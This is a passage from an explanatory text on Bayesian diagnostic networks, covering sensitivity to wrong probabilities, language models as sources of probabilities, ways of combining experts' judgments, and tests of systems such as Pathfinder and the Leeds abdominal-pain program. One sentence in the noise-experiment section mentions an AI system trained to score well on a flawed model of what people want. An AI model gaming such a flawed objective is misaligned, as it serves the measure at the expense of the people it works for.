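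The other summary is the admissible deviation, which is how far a number can move before the most likely diagnosis changes. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.9% before a person with a positive result was more likely to be sick than well. Changing the sensitivity alone could not change the diagnosis, because even if the test found every case, a person with a positive result would have only a 17% chance of being sick.

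These methods usually change one number at a time, so they can miss errors that cause problems in combination. Researchers have studied such errors by changing all the numbers at once.

### Experiments with wrong numbers

*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) tested three networks for liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 variables. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1996) describes the design and tries to explain the results.

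The researchers assumed that the original probabilities were correct and used them to generate artificial patients. They converted each probability p to log-odds, log₁₀[p/(1 − p)], added a random error with standard deviation σ, and converted the result back to a probability. Adding the error to the log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1 and makes errors near 0 and 1 smaller in absolute terms. They used σ values of 1, 2 and 3, which are very large. With σ = 1, a probability of 80% has about a one-in-three chance of ending up below 29% or above 98%.

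The researchers made ten noisy versions of each network at each noise level, separately for three kinds of number: how often a disease causes a finding, the leaks, and how common the diseases are. With the originals, this came to 273 networks and 291,200 runs. The score was the average probability a network gave to the truth. Without noise, it was 0.73 for diseases the patient had and 0.97 for diseases the patient didn't have. Noise lowered the scores, most of all when it affected how often diseases cause findings, but the researchers were surprised by how small the drop was.

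The score itself is part of the explanation. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. One program always says 70%. Another says 100% for a random half of these patients and 40% for the rest. Both give the truth an average probability of 0.58, because the second program's errors cancel out. (Henrion and colleagues use this example but give the figure as 0.56, having added 0.49 and 0.09 incorrectly.) The Brier score distinguishes the two programs, with an average penalty of 0.21 for the first and 0.30 for the second. The researchers acknowledge that the score they used is not proper. It is equivalent to the absolute-difference score, so it can hide the kind of error they were adding. Errors also stop canceling out if a process selects for them, as can happen when an AI system is trained to score well on a flawed model of what people want.

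Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, also criticized the noise, arguing that differences in sensitivity may be valid only while the noisy values of a probability form a single peak. When σ is 1 or more, the values form two peaks, near 0 and near 1, and the 1996 experiment used no σ below 1.

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment with HEPAR II, which has 70 variables, and the records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because the noise made rare diseases look more common. The order of the diagnoses also changed in the individual patients they examined, so they counted how often the correct diagnosis came first. They did the same for seven smaller medical networks learned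 from data. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, but very little while σ was below about 0.2. At σ = 0.2, a probability of 50% typically stays between 39% and 61%, and one of 10% between 7% and 15%.

The researchers also tried biased noise. Making the probabilities too extreme, by raising the largest in each set and lowering the smallest, did less harm than random noise, and making them too cautious did more. This doesn't show that overconfident experts are harmless, because the researchers counted only which disease came first. A network can rank the diseases correctly while giving 99% to diagnoses that are correct 70% of the time.

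In an earlier experiment, Oniśko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy of Medical Diagnostic Systems* (2011), rounded HEPAR II's 2,139 probabilities to coarser and coarser scales. They then repeated the test after replacing the zeros that rounding had created with tiny probabilities, such as 0.001:

| Probabilities rounded to the nearest | Share that are zero | Correct diagnoses with zeros | Correct diagnoses with zeros replaced |
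|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding probabilities to the nearest tenth halved the network's accuracy, almost entirely because some of them became zero. With the zeros replaced, rounding to tenths lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Oniśko and Druzdzel write that even the coarsest scale, on which every probability is close to either 0 or 1, barely affected performance. But with that scale, the network made about a fifth fewer correct diagnoses.

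Pathfinder seems much more fragile. Ng and Abramson (2013), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, first presented in 1990, added random noise to all of its conditional probabilities and ran 60 classic cases on five noisy versions for each amount of noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No noise | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 87.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% |
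| 0.1 | 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% |

Ng and Abramson added the error to the probabilities themselves, not to their log-odds, so even half a percentage point could greatly change a small probability. Some of Pathfinder's probabilities were around one in a million, and raising one of those to 0.5% makes it 5,000 times as large. This probably explains much of the difference from the liver networks, although Pathfinder also had to choose between more than 60 diseases.

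Ng and Abramson concluded that Nathwani's probabilities were very good, because almost any change made the diagnoses worse. However, the builders had already adjusted some probabilities after wrong diagnoses in test cases. If those cases were among the 60, the test favored the original numbers. How common each disease was mattered less, since Pathfinder still got 88.3% of the cases right when Ng and Abramson treated all the diseases as equally common.

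### When errors matter

Diagnosis can tolerate large errors in the estimates because it usually draws on many findings. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of a disease by a likelihood ratio for each finding, assuming the findings are independent given disease status. After several findings that point the same way, the odds might be 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If one ratio is four times too high, the true odds are 250 to 1, which is still 99.6%. When the evidence is balanced, the same error can reverse the diagnosis. If the calculated odds are 2 to 1, the true odds are 1 to 2, and the probability is 33% rather than 67%.

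This can happen when strong pieces of evidence conflict. In Henrion's apple-tree network, the weather records made it 95% likely that there had been damaging cold in the region, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist put the chance of hearing no reports at 2.5% if there had been damaging cold and 95% if there hadn't. The lack of reports therefore lowered the probability of damaging cold to 33%. If the pathologist had said 10% instead of 2.5%, the probability would have been 67%.

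As with the medical test, a small error in the false-positive rate can swamp the true cases of a rare disease, because healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones. Ng and Abramson found that diagnoses based on one feature were also more fragile than those based on many. Noise easily hid hairy cell leukemia, for example, which pathologists recognize by its hairy cells.

A probability of zero does the most damage because no later evidence can raise it. Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never appear in most lymph-node diseases, then saw small numbers of them while evaluating Pathfinder. He watched for them in his daily work over the next year and gave better probabilities. Correcting a zero can also introduce a mistake, because an expert has no reason to fill in table rows for a situation that supposedly never happens and may forget to go back to them when the zero changes. Heckerman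 and Nathwani traced one of Pathfinder's poor results to such a gap.

Henrion and colleagues suspect that networks used for prediction are more sensitive to errors in their probabilities than those used for diagnosis. A prediction often has no later findings to outweigh an error. But prediction cannot magnify an error in the probability of a cause, as Henrion had shown in his earlier paper. The error in the effect is the original error multiplied by P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause), which is never larger than 1.

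### Language models as the expert

If rough numbers are often good enough to start with, a language model might be able to supply them. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave models the diagrams of 80 published networks, from fields such as medicine and finance, and asked the models to fill in the probability tables. In the better of two methods, the researchers described the variables in words, asked for the probability of one value at a time, and then rescaled the answers to add up to 100%.

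The researchers compared the answers with the published tables using KL divergence, which is the expected extra penalty under the logarithmic score for using the model's probabilities if the published ones are right. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall, and most models did better than giving every value the same probability. When the researchers swapped the variables' names at random, the models did little better than random numbers, so their earlier answers evidently depended on what the questions meant. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did worse than ordinary models from the same companies. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

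Nafar and colleagues also treated the answers as a starting point that data could correct. For value i, the combined probability is

pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + total number of cases)

where qᵢ is the language model's probability, cᵢ is the number of real cases with that value, and α is how many imaginary cases the model's opinion counts as. This is how the London cardiologists' opinions became imaginary babies, except that the cardiologists' own ranges set the weight, whereas here the researchers choose it. If α is 10 and the model says 70%, then one positive case out of three brings the probability to 8/13, or 62%. A hundred positives out of 300 would bring it to about 35%.

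This mixture came closer to the published tables with three real cases than the data alone did with 30. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did better. The researchers also tried the method on nine real data sets, with tasks such as predicting which party a member of Congress belonged to. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of a category's cases that a program finds with the share of its claims that are right. With ten training cases, adding GPT-4o's probabilities raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another. The gains were not statistically significant when the networks had all the training data.

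The models may have seen some of the answers before. The 80 networks come from a public collection, and Nafar and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models trained on it. GPT-4o also used the original papers to write the descriptions of the variables, which could contain hints about the answers. Well-known data sets among the nine, such as the Titanic's passenger list, may also have been in the training data.

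The published tables may not be right either. The collection includes a network of heart-disease risks built from 205,087 health records, but experts supplied some or all of the numbers in most of the environmental networks that Drury and colleagues mention. If the same is true of many of the 80 networks, a language model that matches their tables has only matched experts' guesses. The "real cases" in the main experiment can't show whether the tables are right, because the researchers generated the cases from those tables.

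Nafar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Selby and others, who asked language models for probability distributions over single quantities and found that these sometimes improved later analysis. Models also differ in their biases, as experts do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to be overconfident, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when the published probabilities were close to even. A fairer test would use frequencies measured after a model's training ended, which would be neither guesses nor part of its training data.

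## Combining experts who give different numbers

A single veterinarian supplied all of the more than 1,100 probabilities in a Dutch network for detecting classical swine fever, a contagious disease of pigs. The network's builders wanted vets across the European Union to use it, so they checked whether experts elsewhere would have given similar numbers. At meetings in six other countries in 2006 and 2007, they put some of the same questions to 38 pig experts, using the scale of words and numbers from the esophageal cancer project. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues report some of the answers in *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts* (2012):

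| Sign | Dutch expert | Range of other experts | Average of other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, early swine fever only | 29% | 15–95% | 58% |
| Tear marks, early swine fever and a respiratory infection | 66% | 10–100% | 67% |
| Snivelling, infected upper airways | 20% | 26–100% | 74% |
| Snivelling, no such infection | 1% | 5–96% | 30% |

The experts agreed much more on the order of the probabilities than on their values. Of the 29 who gave numbers for both questions about snivelling, 28 thought it was more likely with the infection. Four questions were about tear marks in pigs that had swine fever, alone or with other infections, and 18 of 29 experts put all four probabilities in the order the researchers expected. Random answers without ties would match that order one time in 24. The researchers suggest settling the order with experts first and then asking for the numbers in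 that order.

Even when experts put the probabilities in the same order, differences in size can affect a diagnosis. The Dutch expert's answers make snivelling 20 times as likely with the infection as without it, while the other experts' averages make it only about 2.5 times as likely. Snivelling would therefore be much stronger evidence of infection in a network that used the Dutch expert's numbers than in one that used the averages.

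### Why experts differ

Some experts have seen evidence that others haven't. In one of the six countries, the experts said the questions about classical swine fever (CSF) were hard because "CSF doesn't exist in our country". Other experts at the meetings had run infection experiments.

Averaging is a poor way to combine separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two vets start with even odds that a herd is infected, and each then sees a test result that favors infection by 4 to 1 and says 80%. If they saw two independent tests, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, but if they both read the same laboratory report, the answer is still 80%. The average is 80% in both cases, so an analyst has to ask what each expert's opinion is based on. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) cites the view that overlap in experts' evidence is among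 the biggest difficulties in combining forecasts.

Experts can also understand the same question differently. In the country without swine fever, experts gave an average probability of 21% that a pig with only that disease would have tear marks, compared with 56–75% in the other five countries. A moderator there had translated the questions, and a native speaker who later listened to the recording found mistakes. The experts may have given the probability that a pig would *not* have tear marks, which would make their average for tear marks 79%, close to the other countries' averages. But if they had all answered the reversed question, their average should have fallen for pigs that also had respiratory and intestinal infections. It rose to 43%, so the translation is probably not the whole explanation.

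Finally, some people are better than others at turning what they know into probabilities. The swine fever study can't show which experts were better at this, because it compared them only with each other.

### Two ways to average

When a quantity can take many values, analysts often ask for three percentiles: the 5th, the 50th (the median) and the 95th. The outer two mark the ends of a 90% range. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. The alternative is to average the probabilities that they give to each value. If the possible values run from about −1 to 12, and we spread the probability outside each range evenly, the results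 are:

| Interval | First expert | Second expert | Averaging the probabilities | Averaging the percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 90% | 0.5% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 5 to 6 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 10 to 11 | 0.5% | 90% | 45% | 0.8% |

Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement visible. Averaging the percentiles hides it and produces a range as narrow as either expert's own.

The choice between averaging experts' medians and averaging their full distributions matters even for someone who only wants a single best estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

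### Cooke's classical model

An ordinary average gives every expert the same weight. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed weighting experts by their performance, in a method now called the classical model. To measure this, the analyst adds seed questions to the real ones. Seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst already knows the answers or will soon learn them. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sets out the calculation.

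An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst finds the share of true answers that fell in each interval and calculates

D = 2M Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where M is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the observed share for interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. D is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they move apart. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. These are some possible results with ten seed questions:

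| Below the 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Statisticians commonly treat a score below 0.05 as evidence of poor calibration. The expert in the last row, whose 90% ranges missed six of the ten answers, clearly fails. The ranges from the expert in the second row may be far too wide, but ten questions are too few to tell.

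The model therefore also scores how informative the answers are:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that interval i covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.14.

The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by their informativeness score, sets the product to zero if their accuracy is below a cutoff, and divides each product by the total to get the weights for averaging the experts' distributions. The analyst usually picks the cutoff that makes the combined distribution score best on the seed questions. Accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more, while informativeness scores typically differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

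Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of damage from species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about matters such as the 2006 fish catch, whose figures the government had not yet published. Their accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45, and the expert with the most informative answers had the lowest accuracy. Only two experts received any weight, in proportion to their accuracy multiplied by their informativeness. One scored 0.454 × 0.27 = 0.124 and received 65% of the weight, and the other scored 0.097 × 0.70 = 0.068 and received 35%. Weighting all nine experts equally gave similar medians for the real questions, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

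### Reaching agreement by discussion

Weighting experts accounts for differences in skill, but it can't correct a misunderstood question. If the experts who heard the faulty translation had first done well on correctly translated seed questions, the classical model would have given their wrong answers extra weight. Discussion might have exposed the mistake, and it also lets experts share evidence.

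In the Sheffield method, which its developers distribute with guidance and software as SHELF, experts first write down their own judgments. A facilitator shows them to the group and asks for the reasons. The group then agrees on a distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to adopt a colleague's opinion. The result still depends on how well the facilitator keeps a confident or stubborn person from dominating the group.

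Delphi, which BARD adapted for drawing diagrams, is designed to prevent this by keeping answers anonymous over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer alone, see the other answers, discuss why they differ, and then revise their own in private. The analyst averages the revised answers, using equal weights or weights based on seed questions.

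In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues write that researchers generally agree that structured groups can reduce biases, but still disagree about performance weights. Experts who agree after a discussion are no longer independent, so an analyst shouldn't count their agreement as separate confirmation.

### How well performance weights work

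Most experts do badly on seed questions. In 33 classical-model studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. In about a fifth of the studies, nobody reached 0.05.

Averaging the distributions of all the experts in a study, with equal weight, did much better, and the accuracy score never fell below 0.04. The experts' ranges were often too narrow, and averaging distributions widens them. Averaging percentiles doesn't widen them in the same way, and it gave scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies.

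A fair test of performance weights uses seed questions that were not used to set them. Cooke and colleagues ran this test on 49 studies with 530 experts. For each study, they calculated weights from about 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten seed questions had 45 splits, each with two test questions. Performance weights had a higher combined score (accuracy multiplied by informativeness) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in at least 42 studies would be about 1 in 5 million.

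The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. The average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. In an earlier analysis of the 33 studies, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights roughly doubled informativeness. The verdict therefore depends on multiplying the accuracy and informativeness scores. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

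For single best estimates, how the experts are weighted matters less than whether the analyst averages their medians or their distributions. Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues call these reductions in error of 46% and 65%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of 32% and 39%. Equal weights require no seed questions, so most of the improvement is available without them.

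Performance weights make sense only if the differences between experts are more than luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel and scored the resulting imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times for each study. If experts who did well on one question were no more likely to do well on the next, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

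This is strong evidence that skill persists from one seed question to another. Shuffling was especially unlikely to reproduce the lowest scores, so the case for giving some experts less weight is particularly strong. But the experts answered all the questions in the same study, so the test can't show whether they would do equally well a year later or on a different kind of question.

### Objections and replies

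Ten seed questions, the most common number, provide little information about each expert. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give the same ranges for all ten questions and differ only in four medians. The expert whose four medians are exactly right scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Hanea and Nane advise against taking such differences seriously, but the weights are proportional to these scores. For a workshop of at least a day, they recommend 15 or more seed questions.

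Weights can also change drastically when a few questions change. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the classical model's scores encourage experts to be honest about each quantity. They do so only over a large set of questions, because the accuracy score counts how many answers fell in each range, regardless of which ones. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, defended this with two imaginary weather forecasters who use ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, each on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below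 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The second gets the better Brier score (0.08 compared with 0.17), which Cooke considers a flaw in that kind of scoring. But the second forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so the example shows that the classical model can undervalue an expert whose numbers need only a simple correction.

Clemen also tested performance weights by leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting it with weights based on the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers later used the same approach on larger sets of studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

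Cooke replied that the approach is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, the other 20%, and each is weighted by how well they predicted the tosses. With the full record, their weights are equal and the combined probability of tails is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of the missing tail drops to 32%. Leaving out a question always favors the experts who did badly on it. The objection is sound. The bias also affects tests that leave out two questions in ten, so performance weights won in 42 of 49 studies despite it.

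Cooke's own test at the time used 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. For each study, he set the weights using half of the questions and predicted the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005, and even this assumes that the comparisons are independent, although each study's two comparisons involve the same experts.

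A deeper doubt is whether seed questions represent the real ones. In *There is Data, and then there is Data*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. A published response to their earlier article, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), had objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Those data are relevant, but they mostly show that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. Analysts later learned the answers to the real questions in only two of the 45 classical-model studies up to 2006.

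Economists who combine forecasts have also often found that an equally weighted average does as well as one with weights estimated from past errors, apparently because the estimated weights are unreliable. An analyst who weights experts by their answers to only a few seed questions faces the same problem.

### Finding questions with known answers

Performance weights require questions whose answers the analyst can check. Reputation is not a good substitute. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which colleagues' ratings of each other matched experience and publication records, but not performance. In another study, weighting experts by how often other scientists cited them also gave poor results.

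General-knowledge questions don't work either. Experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field. The best seed questions are about the same subject as the real ones and have answers that will become known soon after the experts respond. For example, an analyst who wants to know how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 could ask about recent years just before the official figures come out. If no such questions are available, the analyst has to use a related subject. For a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, Hanea and Nane suggest asking about the same parasite in another species.

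The seed questions should also take the same form as the real ones. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who did better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Percentile seed questions may therefore be a poor way to choose experts for a Bayesian network, where most questions are about such dependence. Almost all the evidence for the classical model comes from percentiles of continuous quantities, and analysts have rarely used the model for the probabilities of events.

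A builder can avoid this problem by asking experts for a range for a frequency, as the Great Ormond Street researchers did. They could then have compared each of the three cardiologists' ranges with the hospital's records to see who deserved more weight, but the three had already agreed on a single set.

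## Testing the finished diagnostic system

Seed questions test experts one answer at a time. A diagnostic system combines hundreds or thousands of their answers, so its builders also have to test the system as a whole. They can check whether the model looks right to experts, whether it behaves sensibly on made-up cases, whether it diagnoses real patients correctly, and whether patients do better when doctors use it. A system can pass the first three tests without improving patients' outcomes.

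### Tests that need no patients

Builders often turn to experts because they have no data, which also leaves them with little to test the model on. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, list tests that are possible even then. They were building a network of how passengers move through Australian airports. They took their seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, the field that measures hidden traits such as intelligence:

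| Kind of validity | What the builder asks | Airport example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit in with existing research? | Studies of terminals, security and how people find their way |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Baggage delivery affects the time people spend collecting bags |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | All the factors that regulators consider important |
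| Concurrent | Do parts of it match the same parts of related models? | A model of customer satisfaction at the same airport |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Cargo passing through a seaport |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other systems? | Students progressing through school |
| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system does? | If no passengers arrive, the airport processes none |

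Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend checking the diagram, the values of each variable and the probabilities separately before testing how the whole network behaves. This makes some faults easy to find, such as a variable with the values "above 12 people" and "below 12 people", which omits exactly 12. Extreme cases, such as an airport with no passengers, make good tests because everyone knows what should happen.

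Asking experts whether the model looks right is one of the most common tests and also the weakest. Builders often ask the same experts who supplied the model, and those experts rarely disagree with their own earlier judgments. Pitchforth and Mengersen call this criterion contamination. They suggest reserving some experts to judge the finished model, perhaps by having them try to pick it out from several plausible versions. If there are too few experts for this, the builders can ask them to criticize their own answers as a rival would.

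Experts can still fail to notice what is missing. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* describes a network that lacked some risk factors known from published research, because the clinicians who helped build it had not mentioned them or had ranked them too low. When the researchers asked the spinal experts validating the network what to add, the experts could not agree on a single factor.

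Most of the tests in the table compare a network with opinions, publications or other models, which may contain the same mistakes. Pitchforth and Mengersen allow builders to test predictions against a hypothetical model when they have no data. Their framework was only a proposal in 2013, and they had yet to apply it fully to the airport network. The framework is useful for finding faults, but a network that passes could still misdiagnose most patients.

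### Computer against surgeons in Leeds

One of the first thorough tests on real patients took place in 1971 at a hospital in Leeds, England. A team led by Tim de Dombal had written a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. The program used Bayes' rule to choose among seven conditions, with probabilities taken from the records of earlier patients. The team had first checked which symptoms and signs different doctors interpreted in the same way. They defined those precisely and left out the others. Hasman reviews the program's history in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*.

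Over 11 months, the team compared the program's diagnoses with the doctors' for 304 patients. The program used what the registrar, a fairly experienced surgical trainee, found when first examining the patient. The team did not show the doctors the program's answers. The final diagnosis, which served as the gold standard, usually came from an operation, so it was largely independent of both the program and the doctors' first opinions.

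| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons (junior doctors), 266 patients | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Computer program | 91.8% |

The most senior doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted ten cases as errors by the program that it could not have got right. Eight of these patients had conditions that were not on its list, and for the other two the doctors could not agree on what to enter. Even so, the program made 25 errors and the senior doctors made 62. It recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors recognized 75. Among patients with "non-specific" pain, which had no apparent cause, the program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six and the senior doctors in 27.

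The gold standard was less reliable for non-specific pain, which was the final diagnosis for about half the patients. Surgeons operated on some of these patients and found nothing, but others recovered without surgery, so a mild appendicitis that settled on its own could have been recorded as non-specific pain.

The Leeds team also tested the program with probabilities that clinicians had estimated. Its performance fell significantly, and the team concluded that builders still needed large surveys of real patients. This test is unusually direct because it compares experts' probabilities with measured ones in the same program. The result seems to conflict with the experiments on liver networks, where large errors often did little harm. The reason may be that those experiments mostly used random errors, which can cancel out over many findings, while doctors may repeat the same kind of mistake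 from one finding to the next.

### Pathfinder against its own expert

The Leeds team could check most of its diagnoses through surgery, but Pathfinder's builders found it much harder to decide what should count as correct. Heckerman and Nathwani wanted to know whether it had been worth spending about 40 extra hours to replace simple Bayes with a network that included dependencies between findings. They used 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. These were probably at least as difficult as the cases for which a pathologist would consult the program. A pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani examined the slides and entered her findings into both versions.

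As in the earlier comparison of inference methods, Nathwani rated each version's probabilities on a scale from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them. The average was 7.99 for simple Bayes and 8.94 for the newer version, a difference significant at the 0.007 level.

To find out why, the builders examined every case in which the ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. The newer version did better in 12 of these cases and worse in three. Modeling dependence contributed to eight of the 12 improvements, but the pathologist had observed findings that depended on each other in only three of those eight. In the other five, the newer version did better because Nathwani had been able to give better probabilities.

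One question Nathwani had to answer concerned the color of the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, in large lymph cells. The first version of Pathfinder needed the probability of each color for each disease. Because the color also depends on the kind of cell, he had to average over the kinds in his head. For the newer version, he judged the probabilities separately for each kind of cell, so the extra arrow between kind of cell and color helped mainly by making his questions easier.

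In another case, the improvement came from splitting one disease into two. Necrotizing lymphadenitis has a form called Kikuchi's, which never produces large numbers of plasma cells (a type of immune cell), and another form, which always produces dead tissue. Finding many plasma cells and no dead tissue in a lymph node therefore rules out both forms, but a program that treats them as one disease can fail to rule them out. Suppose each form accounts for half the patients, 40% of those with Kikuchi's have no dead tissue, and 50% of those with the other form have many plasma cells. In the combined group, 20% have no dead tissue and 25% have many plasma cells. If the program assumes these findings are independent, it calculates that 5% of patients have both, when the correct figure is zero.

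A difference of one point in the ratings doesn't tell us how much better off a patient would be. The builders therefore also calculated how much harm each version's diagnoses would cause. Nathwani's own probabilities, based on the pathologist's list of findings, again served as the gold standard, and he supplied the utilities by imagining that he was the patient. The score was

loss = expected utility of the gold-standard diagnosis − expected utility of Pathfinder's diagnosis

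where both terms use the gold-standard probabilities. Suppose Nathwani thinks a patient has a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. Let missing Hodgkin's cost 50,000 micromorts and treating it needlessly cost 20,000. Diagnosing mononucleosis then has an expected cost of 5,000 and diagnosing Hodgkin's one of 18,000, so a program that chooses Hodgkin's has a loss of 13,000. A program that gives mononucleosis a probability of 80% would still choose it and lose nothing, even though its probability is off by ten points.

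| | Simple Bayes | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses matching the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

Nathwani was willing to pay $20 to avoid one micromort, which made the improvement worth about $6,000 per case. At a combined rate of $400 an hour for the builders, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. But this estimate depends on very few patients. Only six cases contributed to the first version's loss, and the reported standard deviation implies that one of them accounted for at least almost half of it. The difference between the versions' losses had a significance level of 0.08. The calculation also assumes that pathologists would never overrule Pathfinder, though they would probably catch some of its mistakes.

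The greater weakness is that the test was circular, like the earlier comparison. Nathwani's own loss was zero by definition, so the program could never score better than he did. If he and the program made the same mistake, it counted as a success.

Heckerman and Nathwani acknowledge that their design could not reveal cases in which the program did better than the expert, who was Nathwani himself. They argue that the program's small loss is therefore strong evidence that it was at least as accurate as he was. They found no significant difference between the program's loss and Nathwani's loss of zero, but the evidence is weaker than they claim because a test with only three disagreements was very unlikely to detect a difference.

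The builders had reasons for not using the patient's true disease as the gold standard. When experts look at a slide, they often recognize the disease at once and then report mostly the features that confirm it, so both versions of the system do well. Pathologists who don't specialize in lymph nodes overlook or misread some features. In a separate study that used the true disease, these mistakes completely hid the difference between the two versions.

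This makes Nathwani's judgment a reasonable standard for comparing how two programs handle the same findings. But if misread slides can hide the whole benefit of better probabilities, a patient at an ordinary hospital may gain more from a program that helps the pathologist recognize features. Pathfinder included a library of more than 4,000 images for this purpose.

### Repairing the esophageal cancer network

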